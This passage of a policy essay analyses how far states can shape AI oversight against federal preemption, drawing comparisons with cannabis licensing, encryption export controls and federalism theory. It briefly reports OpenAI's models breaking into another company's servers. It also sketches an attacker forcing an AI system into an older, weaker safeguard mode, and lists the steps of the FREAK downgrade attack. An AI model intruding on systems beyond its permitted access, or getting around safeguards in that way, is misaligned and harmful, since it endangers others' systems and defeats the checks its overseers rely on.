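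The December order has a clearer exception for state procurement. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* lists it alongside exceptions for child safety and data centres. If Congress passed a bill with the same exception, California could keep buying Claude while the Pentagon excluded it. Newsom's instruction to review federal supply-chain-risk designations would also remain in force, because it governs only how California chooses its own suppliers.

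The exception covers state laws that are "otherwise lawful", so the limits in *Gould* and *Crosby* would still apply. It also would not help California if a federal order took a model off the market, as happened with Fable 5.

California's planned certificates for AI suppliers would be harder to classify as purchasing conditions or regulation if they covered more than the product being bought. If California asked a company to certify how it manages catastrophic risk in all its models, the company could argue that this was an obligation on a developer, which the FRONTIER Act would forbid. Whether that argument succeeds could depend on how many companies sell to the state, since a condition that nearly every large developer has to accept works much like a law.

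An exception for procurement could even preserve part of SB 53. If Congress displaced the law, California could write some of SB 53's duties into state contracts and buy only from companies that publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state. Anthropic would presumably accept, because it already has to do both. A developer with no state contracts could ignore the condition. A court would have to decide whether California was choosing a reliable supplier or, like Wisconsin in *Gould*, using its purchases to enforce a policy that Congress had preempted.

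## Cannabis: state licensing under a federal ban

Cannabis shows what happens when a state licenses sales that federal law makes a crime. None of the AI cases so far shows this, because no federal statute bans an AI model outright. Congress banned cannabis in 1970, and most states now license people to sell it. A shop in Denver holds a state licence, admits state inspectors and collects state tax, yet it commits a federal crime each time it sells cannabis to a recreational customer.

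The federal ban is in the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana, the statute's name for cannabis, in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, for drugs with no accepted medical use. Forty states have since legalised medical use. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia have also removed some criminal penalties for recreational use by adults, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

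### Why both laws stand

Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants at her home in California to treat back pain, as state law allowed. In August 2002, county deputies and agents of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) came to her home. The deputies concluded that she was obeying state law, but the DEA agents destroyed the plants. Monson sued together with Angel Raich, whose caregivers grew cannabis for her for free. They argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to plants that nobody sold or took across a state line.

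In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against two California patients who used home-grown medical cannabis. It relied on a 1942 case about a farmer who grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and used it on his own farm. His extra wheat hardly affected the national price, but the extra wheat of all such farmers together did. Similarly, the Court reasoned, home-grown cannabis could enter the illegal national market, and agents could not easily tell it from other cannabis. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that the ruling ended California's experiment with medical cannabis.

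California's medical cannabis experiment continued because the Court had held only that state permission is no defence to a federal charge. The state had stopped punishing patients, and under the anti-commandeering rule Congress could not order it to start again.

A state that licenses a cannabis shop goes further than one that leaves patients alone, because it approves what Congress forbids. But in 21 U.S.C. 903, Congress expressly declined to occupy the field of drug regulation, and the Controlled Substances Act displaces a state drug law only if "the two cannot consistently stand together". Arizona, by contrast, lost its immigration registration rule because Congress had occupied that field. A person can also obey both state and federal cannabis law by not selling cannabis.

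Courts have disagreed about what else counts as a conflict. In *Emerald Steel* (2010), which involved an employer who dismissed a medical cannabis user, the Oregon Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the state's authorisation of medical use, because a state may not permit what Congress prohibits. By contrast, the Michigan Supreme Court in *Ter Beek v. City of Wyoming* (2014) upheld the state's promise not to penalise patients, reasoning that federal officers remained free to enforce federal law.

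Nebraska and Oklahoma sued Colorado, complaining that its licensed cannabis was crossing their borders. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting, and it has never decided whether a state may license cannabis shops.

### Federal tolerance

The Justice Department could have raided the first shops, but in August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum listing eight priorities, such as keeping cannabis away from minors, criminal gangs and other states. Prosecutors were generally to leave enforcement to the state if it regulated its market strictly and these priorities were not at stake. The memorandum created no legal rights, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew it on 4 January 2018.

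Sessions left the decision to each federal prosecutor, and no wave of prosecutions followed. This was partly because Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, held up the Justice Department's nominees until President Trump assured him that the department would leave Colorado's industry alone.

Medical cannabis had firmer protection. Since December 2014, Congress has attached a rider to the Justice Department's budget that forbids it to spend money on preventing states from implementing their medical cannabis laws. The department argued that the rider protected only the states themselves. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that prosecuting the people a state has authorised stops the state's law from working. To be protected, defendants had to show that they had fully complied with state law, so a grower with 100 plants where the state allowed 99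 could lose the protection.

The Ninth Circuit also warned that the rider did not make anything legal. If Congress let it lapse, the department could prosecute people for what they had done while it was in force, subject to the limitation period, which is five years for most federal crimes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rider has never covered recreational cannabis.

### Rescheduling in 2026

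In April 2026 the federal government began to legalise part of the trade. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved cannabis products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and cannabis under a state medical licence to Schedule III, which covers drugs with accepted medical uses. All other cannabis stayed in Schedule I. A shop that serves both patients and recreational customers may therefore hold cannabis from the same harvest under two federal schedules.

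The order, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), relies on the states for much of the supervision. A state licence is conclusive evidence that the holder may trade under state law. The DEA must register the holder unless that would be against the public interest or a drug treaty, and the federal registration ends automatically if the state withdraws the licence. Registered firms may follow their state's rules on security, disposal and, mostly, labelling. Blanche called this cooperative federalism. California's SB 53 gives AI developers the reverse option, letting them satisfy the state by following a federal reporting standard.

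Blanche skipped the usual rulemaking by using a power to schedule drugs as treaties require. One treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, obliges a government agency to buy the entire cannabis crop. The DEA does this almost entirely on paper. For example, if a grower set a price of $1, the DEA would buy the harvest for $1 and sell it back for $1 plus an administrative fee.

By late October the DEA had registered more than 900 dispensaries in seven states. It gave other applicants until 29 November to fix their supply chains, Hasse (2026) reported in *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries*. A registered distributor may take cannabis only from registered growers or other registered distributors. The agency had also rejected businesses in at least six states and Washington, D.C., Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses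 That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*.

Cannabis companies sued over the new restrictions. The DEA replied that its October guidance had "changed nothing" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*). On 25 November a federal appeals court paused the restrictions. The pause covered the deadline for companies that had applied on time, but not DEA orders asking applicants to show why they should not be refused registration (Gilmore, 2026, *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know*).

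The pause may have been brief. In December, MMJ International Holdings announced in *D.C. Circuit Rejects Marijuana Operators' Emergency Stay* (2026) that the court had refused the companies' request. MMJ opposes the April order and has an interest in how people read the ruling.

States have taken both sides. In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked the D.C. Circuit to review the April order. Angell (2026) reports in *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge* that three Republican-led states supported the cannabis companies in November, arguing that the DEA's restrictions would harm state programmes and patients.

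A separate proceeding will decide whether all cannabis moves to Schedule III. The hearing opened on 29 June and took eleven days. In October Judge Derek Julius refused to reopen it for testimony about a report criticising how federal agencies schedule drugs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. The parties filed their final briefs in early November, and Julius does not appear to have made his recommendation by early December.

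Even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III, a recreational sale would remain a federal crime. Medical sellers still have a legal problem too, because food and drug law prohibits putting an unapproved drug into interstate commerce, and the FDA has never approved the plant itself.

### When the state handles the product

A state can license cannabis shops without handling the drug, so the closest parallel to California buying Claude is a state that grows, stocks or hands out cannabis itself.

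A Utah law passed in December 2018 would have had a state-run central pharmacy fill patients' cannabis orders and send them to county health departments for collection. County lawyers, including Salt Lake County's district attorney, Sim Gill, warned that this could expose health workers to federal drug charges. In September 2019 the legislature dropped the state-run system and allowed up to 14 private pharmacies.

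The budget rider then in force would have made a prosecution difficult, but Utah was evidently unwilling to make its employees depend on a clause that Congress has to renew with every budget. The private pharmacists chose to take on the same legal risk.

Colorado's constitution required police to return seized cannabis to patients whom a jury had acquitted. In *People v. Crouse* (2017), the Colorado Supreme Court held 4–3 that federal law overrode this duty, because an officer who returns cannabis is distributing it. The federal Controlled Substances Act protects officers who are lawfully enforcing drug laws, but the majority held that an officer cannot be acting lawfully while breaking the act. Courts in California and Oregon had read the same protection more broadly and let police return cannabis.

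Unlike Utah, Louisiana went ahead. It gave its first growing licences to two public universities, Louisiana State and Southern, which hired private companies to run the operations. Patients began buying the products in August 2019. In Washington State, the small town of North Bonneville opened a publicly owned recreational shop in 2015, even though the rider did not protect it. Federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over either venture. Utah's lawyers were right about the law, but the risk of prosecution was probably small.

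Louisiana's own universities had grown cannabis, yet in 2026 the state went to court against a federal order that would make such work easier to do legally.

### Testing without federal standards

Federal agencies set safety standards for food, medicines and pesticides, but for decades they set almost none for state-licensed cannabis, so each state had to write its own. Jameson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of State-Level Regulations for Cannabis Contaminants*, found that 36 states and the District of Columbia regulated 679 contaminants between them. One state's limit for a contaminant could be up to 10,000 times another's, so a batch that was legal to sell in one state could be illegal to sell in another.

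The states also had to rely on private laboratories to measure strength, usually as the percentage of THC, the main intoxicating compound. Growers typically choose and pay the laboratory, and customers pay more for stronger cannabis, so a laboratory that reports high numbers attracts business. For *Uncomfortably high*, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) bought 23 samples from ten Colorado dispensaries and retested them. The samples averaged about 15 per cent THC. In 70 per cent of them, THC was more than 15 per cent below the labelled figure (for example, less than 17 per cent THC in a jar labelled 20 per cent). Three samples had only half the highest strength on the label.

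A study of one part of Colorado cannot establish how common THC inflation is nationally, but data from other states also suggest it occurs. Zoorob (2021), in the *Journal of Cannabis Research*, found that many more products in Nevada and Washington had reported THC levels just above 20 per cent than just below it. Plants would not naturally produce this pattern, but it would arise if sellers wanted labels starting with a 2.

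The federal ban explains only part of this. A national regulator could have set one method and checked the laboratories against each other. Such checks are hard to do with real samples because sending cannabis across a state line is a crime. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology began a programme to compare laboratories, it used hemp, the legal low-THC form of the plant. But the states chose to let growers pay for their own tests, and a state can correct that without federal help. California required its laboratories to use a single method for measuring THC from January 2024.

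State licensing may also have had benefits. In 2019 thousands of Americans suffered lung injuries from vaping, mostly after using illegal THC products that contained vitamin E acetate. Wing and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA Network Open*, found about 1.7 cases per million people in states with legal recreational sales, compared with more than 8 per million elsewhere. A simple explanation is that people with a licensed shop nearby bought fewer illegal cartridges, but states differ in many other ways, so the study cannot prove that licensing prevented injuries.

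### Research and banking

From 1968 until 2021, American researchers could legally give their subjects only cannabis from the University of Mississippi. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara et al., 2017) found that this cannabis was weaker and less varied than what state-licensed shops sold, so scientists were studying a different product from the one the public used.

Some researchers worked around the ban. A University of Colorado team could not bring shop-bought cannabis into its laboratory, so it drove a van to the homes of 121 volunteers who used cannabis regularly. They used their own cannabis indoors, then came out to the van for blood samples and tests of memory and balance (Bidwell and colleagues, 2020, in *JAMA Psychiatry*). The team learned a good deal about highly concentrated products that Mississippi did not supply, but it could not assign products at random, as a clinical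 trial would.

The April order removes some of these obstacles. Federally registered researchers may now buy from state licensees that are also federally registered, without being punished for their choice of supplier. But Congress's special registration rules for cannabis research still apply, and researchers still may not buy from recreational shops that lack a medical licence.

Cannabis companies also had trouble getting bank accounts, because a bank that accepts the proceeds of a federal crime risks a money-laundering charge. In guidance from 2014, the Treasury tells banks that serve cannabis companies to file regular reports on them. In the early 2020s around 700 to 800 banks and credit unions reported such customers, fewer than one in ten nationwide. Many shops worked largely in cash, which made them attractive to robbers and harder for tax inspectors to check. Between 2019 and 2022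 the House of Representatives passed protections for these banks seven times, but none became law.

Colorado tried to solve the cannabis industry's banking problem itself by chartering a credit union, Fourth Corner, in 2014. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused to give the credit union the account it needed to move money through the national payment system, so it could not open. Colorado's authority to license growers, shops and laboratories did not extend to providing access to that system.

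The tax code added a further cost. Section 280E denies ordinary deductions to businesses that deal illegally in Schedule I or II drugs, although they may still subtract the cost of the goods they sell. For a shop with sales of $1 million, the difference can be very large:

| | Ordinary shop | Shop under Section 280E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Rent, wages and other expenses | $300,000 | $300,000 |
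| Actual profit before tax | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Taxable income | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Federal tax at 21 per cent | $21,000 | $84,000 |

Under the April order, this rule no longer applies to state medical licensees, but it still applies to recreational sellers, who have the most to gain from the wider rescheduling.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Commentators on AI policy sometimes cite cannabis as proof that states can go their own way when Washington disapproves. A state that buys a model the Pentagon has excluded is in a stronger legal position than one that licenses cannabis. A designation under Section 4713 does not make it a crime for a California employee to use Claude, so the state does not need a budget rider or a promise from the attorney general. The warnings that Utah's county lawyers gave about cannabis would not apply either.

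The cannabis comparison overstates a state's power to keep a model available after the federal government orders it off the market. Cannabis can be grown, tested and sold within one state. To shut that industry down, federal agents would have to act against thousands of businesses without help from the state police, who make most drug arrests. A hosted model like Claude runs on computers that one company controls, often in another state. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable 5 away from every state with a single letter. California's position then resembled that of Fourth Corner, which had a valid state charter but no access to the national system it depended on.

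| Product | What federal law restricts | Who breaks federal law by ignoring the restriction | Could a state keep its supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational cannabis | Growing, selling and possessing it | Everyone involved, including state employees | Yes, from growers inside the state |
| Claude under the Section 4713 designation | Its use in Pentagon systems | Nobody, when a state buys it for its own work | Yes, as long as Anthropic sells it |
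| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Access by foreign persons without a licence | Anthropic | No, once Anthropic switched it off |
| An open-weight model that Congress banned (hypothetical) | Whatever Congress chose to forbid | Possibly anyone running a copy | Yes, on its own servers |

Cannabis most closely resembles the last case, in which a state university has downloaded a model's published weights and can keep running the model whatever happens to its maker. If Congress made possession a crime, then under *Raich* the ban would probably reach even a copy that never left campus, since copies spread far more easily than plants. Like Utah's health workers, the university's staff could then face federal charges. The state could refuse to help enforce the ban but could not protect them from those charges, and the market participant rule does not permit anyone to commit a crime.

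The tolerance that cannabis sellers enjoyed would also be harder to get for AI. The federal government could ignore Colorado's shops partly because most of any harm would fall on Coloradans. Nebraska and Oklahoma did complain, but about bags of cannabis brought over the border in cars. A power grid attack carried out with a model's help could have victims in any state, and if the federal government feared one, a memorandum like Cole's would be much harder to defend.

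The evidence on cannabis testing applies only partly to AI models. Each cannabis harvest is different, so a laboratory result from Nevada is of little use in judging a jar in Colorado. Two states that use the same version of Claude can rely on each other's tests if their settings and safeguards are similar. Researchers also need no federal registration to study most models. A ban like the one on cannabis would remove that advantage. Under the cannabis ban, some scientists had to park outside their subjects' homes to study a drug that was sold nearby.

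## Encryption: federal limits on a product that governments also bought

Encryption software is more like an AI model than cannabis is, because a company can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad over a telephone line. In the 1990s the federal government controlled it with export licences, as it did two Anthropic models in June 2026. Federal agencies and banks also relied on strong encryption, so the main conflict was inside the federal government. Intelligence officials wanted to read foreign messages, while other officials wanted secure computers and strong American software companies. The states played almost no part until 2016, when a few state legislators tried to ban phones that nobody could unlock.

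### Weapons-grade software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with missiles and ammunition. Companies needed the department's approval to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supported these controls because it could not read well-encrypted messages.

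The government did not want to expose the world's banks, however, so it let products meant only for banking use encryption of any strength, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested. American companies could also usually get licences for their foreign subsidiaries. Ordinary mass-market software could leave the country easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, with a separate limit of 512 bits for the longer keys that two computers use to agree on a secret. The Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

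Software sold inside the United States had no limit on key length, and the strongest American software used 128-bit keys. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. A 128-bit key therefore has 2⁸⁸, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to break a 40-bit message in eight days. It tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every key would take:

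| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits (the federal standard of the time) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits (strong domestic software) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

The 56-bit figure is misleading because specialised machines are much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Even a machine a billion times faster than the student's would need about 10¹⁶ years to try every 128-bit key.

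The export limit also weakened the encryption in software that Americans used. Netscape offered a 40-bit version of its web browser on the internet, where foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in boxes to Americans. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows systems worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often did not. The Council found that writing a second version cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting it cost much more. About half of American vendors' sales were to foreign customers, so a single weak version often made commercial sense.

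The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose programs with encryption built in, so restricting American products made a difference. But major powers wrote their own encryption, and one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The controls worked best against foreigners who would have used whatever came with their software, and less well against the governments the NSA most wanted to watch.

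### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. The NSA had designed a chip called Clipper for telephones and other devices. According to the White House, the manufacturer would deposit two keys for each device in separate databases, and officials could get them only with legal authority for a wiretap.

The administration encouraged use of the chip through government purchases and export rules, without ordering anyone to use it. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand devices with money from assets the Justice Department had seized, as a White House fact sheet directed. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the design as a federal standard, and the White House (1994) announced that companies could export products containing the chip to most countries. A company that wanted to sell strong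 encryption abroad therefore had a reason to accept the government's access.

The government's key escrow system never caught on in the private sector, according to Route Fifty's *NIST retires security standards* (2015). Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that users could defeat the access system. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that a device was sending police the information they needed, but a user could try at most 65,536 possibilities to find a false value that passed the check. The government formally withdrew the standard in October 2015.

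An order of several thousand telephones was too small to make manufacturers change what they sold to other customers. California would have more influence with its planned certificates for AI suppliers because the state's budget is much larger.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as an arms exporter would. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected his source code, the human-readable text of a program.

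A federal district judge agreed in 1996 that source code was speech. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, holding that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that officials could stop speech before anyone heard it. The panel relied on cryptographers' use of source code to explain their ideas to one another, and it did not hold that all software was speech.

The government asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The court agreed and, in an order of 30 September, withdrew the panel's opinion. It never reheard the case, because the government loosened the export rules a few months later. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and in 2003 a judge dismissed his case, telling him to come back if the government made a concrete threat. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, though people often cite *Bernstein*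 as having settled that code is speech. A better authority is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the export rules violated it.

A developer who wanted to publish an AI model's weights despite an export control would probably rely on these cases. The weights are harder to defend as speech than the source code that trains the model, because people can't read ideas from billions of numbers.

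### How the limits ended

President Clinton took commercial encryption off the Munitions List in a memorandum of 15 November 1996 (White House, 1996). From the end of that year, the Commerce Department licensed it under rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The first change favoured banks and products with a "key recovery" feature, which let someone other than the user obtain the key, much as Clipper would have.

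In 1998 the administration eased the rules for 56-bit products and retreated from key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries the government listed as supporting terrorism. The rules followed in January 2000. Some controls and reporting duties remained, but the 40-bit limit no longer restricted ordinary software.

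Congress debated encryption bills throughout these years but passed none that settled the issue. The president could therefore loosen the controls by changing regulations, the same way earlier presidents had tightened them.

### FREAK and Logjam

The web's main security protocol, now called TLS, dates from the years of the export limit. Its designers had to let a website use strong encryption with American browsers and weak encryption with foreign ones. They therefore had the browser and the website select a setting at the start of each connection, and the choices included "export-grade" settings. Many websites still accepted those settings 15 years after the government dropped the limit.

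In March 2015 researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, at the French institute INRIA, announced a flaw called FREAK. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains how an attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, could exploit it:

1. The victim's browser asks the website for a normal, strong connection.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for an export-grade one.
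3. The website sends back a weak 512-bit key with its genuine signature.
4. The browser should reject a key it did not ask for, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker, who has worked out the secret behind the weak key, can now read and alter everything the two exchange.

Working out the secret behind a weak key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many websites created one such key when their server started and reused it until the next restart, so an attacker could pay once and attack visitors for days. Green reported that the sites accepting export-grade keys included those of the White House, the IRS and the NSA.

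Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted the weak keys. Many of these servers belonged to a few large companies that deliver web pages for others, and once those companies had changed their settings, the share fell to 6.5 per cent within a week. On 10 March the weak keys still worked on the sites of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the state of Ohio, which had had no say in the federal rule that created the problem.

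Logjam came two months after FREAK and worked against another way of agreeing on a key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traced it to the protocol itself. The website's signature covered its weak key but not the choice of export-grade encryption, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had changed that choice. Most of the vulnerable sites also shared the same large prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

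A third flaw, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It let attackers use a server's support for an obsolete 1995 protocol, which also had export-grade settings, against modern connections. The first scans found these shares of servers at risk:

| Flaw | Among the million most popular sites | Among all servers with trusted certificates |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% |
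| DROWN, March 2016 | 25% | 22% |

These figures show how many sites were open to attack, but nobody knows how many attackers exploited them. Export limits were not the only cause of FREAK, which also needed a browser bug. But the bug would have been harmless if no server had offered weak keys, and Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the limits before engineers designed the protocol.

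### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook, a health inspector for San Bernardino County in California, and his wife shot and killed 14 people at a county event. Police killed them both. The county had bought Farook an iPhone for work, and it agreed to let the FBI search the phone. But the FBI did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

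On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at an iPhone's passcode. The government argued that it had a warrant and the owner's consent, and that it wanted to unlock only one phone. Apple replied that the same software could unlock other phones, that Congress had never given courts the power to demand it, and that forcing engineers to write code amounted to compelling speech. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted the argument about Congress in a separate case over a drug dealer's phone.

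No higher court decided the question. On 28 March the Justice Department dropped its request, announcing that the FBI had got into the phone with an outsider's help. A 2018 report by the department's inspector general found that the FBI unit trying to get into the phone had asked another FBI unit for help only shortly before the government went to court. One of the second unit's suppliers had already nearly finished a method.

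The county played only a minor part in the dispute but could have prevented it. It had paid for software that lets an employer unlock its staff's phones but had not installed it on Farook's. A public buyer that needs access to its own devices can usually arrange this when it buys them, without weakening the security of anyone else's.

### The state bills and the ENCRYPT Act

By the time of the court order, legislators in New York and California had introduced bills against phones that their makers could not unlock. Both bills would have fined sellers $2,500 per phone, nearly four times the starting price of a new iPhone. The California bill's sponsor later changed it to punish companies that could not obey a court order to unlock a phone. The California bill died in committee without a vote in April 2016, and New York's bill never got out of committee either.

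Opponents of the bills disagreed about their likely effect. The EFF thought they would fail because Californians could buy a phone in another state or download an encrypted messaging app. TechFreedom's *States Shouldn't Ban Encryption* argued that California in particular can impose its rules on the rest of the country. The outcome would have depended on whether Apple made a special phone for California, which buyers could have avoided by driving to Nevada, or sold one model everywhere, which would have given people in Nevada the weaker phone too.

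On 10 February 2016, four members of Congress from both parties introduced the ENCRYPT Act to prevent either result. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who led them, called fifty different encryption standards a "recipe for disaster", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Congressmembers Lieu, Farenthold, DelBene, and Bishop Introduce ENCRYPT Act* (2016). The U.S. House of Representatives' *ENCRYPT Act of 2016* (2016) would not have let a state "mandate or request" that a company weaken its product's security for surveillance or searches, or keep the ability to decrypt its customers' data. It also would have stopped states from banning a product because it used encryption.

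The bill was worded as an order to the states, which could have raised a problem under *Murphy*. A court would probably have upheld the ban on mandates, though, because it gave companies a right to sell secure products. The ban on requests was more doubtful, since a company can refuse a request. The bill also made no exception for a state's own purchases, so a county buying work phones might have violated it by asking the manufacturer for phones the county could search.

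The ENCRYPT Act would have left the federal government free to make the demands it barred states from making. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it, but they never formally introduced it. The last major action on the ENCRYPT Act came on 29 February 2016, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4528*. Lieu and others reintroduced the act in later years, but Congress does not appear to have passed any version by early December 2026.

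### What carries over to AI

When a company sells one version of a product nationwide, one state's rule can affect customers in every state. State AI laws could have this effect when they regulate how a company trains a model, because training a separate model for California would cost far more than maintaining a second version of a browser. If California required developers to remove certain biological data before training, users in Texas would also get a model trained without that data.

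The effect is weaker for rules about what a model produces. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter answers by the user's location, as xAI said it would do for some images. The cost of separating users still matters, and when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access in June 2026, Anthropic cut off Americans too. Courts also let state laws have considerable effects in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate.

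Encryption also shows that a restriction can leave weaknesses in software long after its repeal. The same could happen with AI if a rule made developers build a second, weaker mode into their systems. For example, a federal licence might require an older set of safeguards for certain foreign customers, with the software choosing between the old and new safeguards at the start of each session. If the developer kept the old set after the rule ended so that existing customers' programs would not break, an attacker might find a way to make the system select it for everyone.

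A developer could remove such a mode from a model it hosts in one change, whereas the export-grade settings were on millions of servers with different owners. Published weights are more like those servers, since the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A government that lifts a restriction could reduce the risk by telling companies when to remove whatever they built to comply with it, and as a buyer it could require its suppliers to do so. When FREAK was disclosed, the federal government had allowed strong encryption for 15 years and was still paying for websites that accepted export-grade encryption.

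## Does divided authority help or harm AI safety oversight?

The export limit on encryption was a single national rule, so when it turned out badly, it left websites in every state vulnerable. This is a reason to be wary of one national rule for AI. But a state would have struggled to judge the limit for itself, because the NSA knew far more about foreign codes than any state did. Long before AI, scholars of federalism debated this trade-off between containing mistakes and using national expertise.

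### Theories of federalism

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

The argument for letting states experiment applies well to their own purchases of AI. If Claude writes bad summaries for California's clerks, the damage falls mostly on Californians, and other states can learn from it. The argument is weaker for regulating frontier models, because people everywhere use the same models. A lenient state could let a developer endanger people elsewhere, and a strict one could delay a model that other states want.

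*Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) describes a different source of state power. States often run federal programmes and can use that position to resist federal policy from the inside. California, for example, influenced national car emission standards through a role that the federal Clean Air Act gave it. States have no such role in AI oversight because Congress has created no federal AI programme for them to run. The article also suggests that weaker legal protection for state autonomy might push states into stronger forms of dissent.

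*Against Preemption* (Hills, 2007) has the most useful theory for the AI bills. Hills thinks courts should be slow to infer that a federal statute displaces state law, because companies that dislike differing state laws will lobby Congress for a single rule. That lobbying leads to an open national debate on contentious subjects that Congress tends to avoid.

Events since 2025 have partly borne this out. AI companies and their allies wanted relief from state laws, and Congress first considered a moratorium that offered little in return. After it failed, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote bills that combined preemption with federal safety duties. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expected any preemption of state AI laws to need a bipartisan compromise of this sort. But Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. State laws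 were also not the only pressure on Congress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers.

### The cost of differing laws

The most common objection to state AI laws is the cost of complying with many of them at once. Most published estimates concern laws on subjects other than AI safety. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) asked four large language models to estimate the cost of complying with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. They were not based on what any firm has actually spent.

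The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, discusses a more conventional estimate in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. California commissioned economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University to assess its new privacy rules, which include cybersecurity risk assessments and an opt-out from automated decisions.

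Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for SB 53 or New York's equivalent, which cover far fewer companies than AB 1018 would have. The top of Rinehart's range, $600,000 a year, would be 0.12 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Delay could cost more if a company held back a model until its lawyers were satisfied about every state's rules.

Another objection is that state laws may contradict each other. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* argues that differing rules are more disruptive for AI than for cars, because people worldwide can use a model within minutes of its release. However, the first states to regulate frontier models have been copying each other.

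New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law.

| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
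| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
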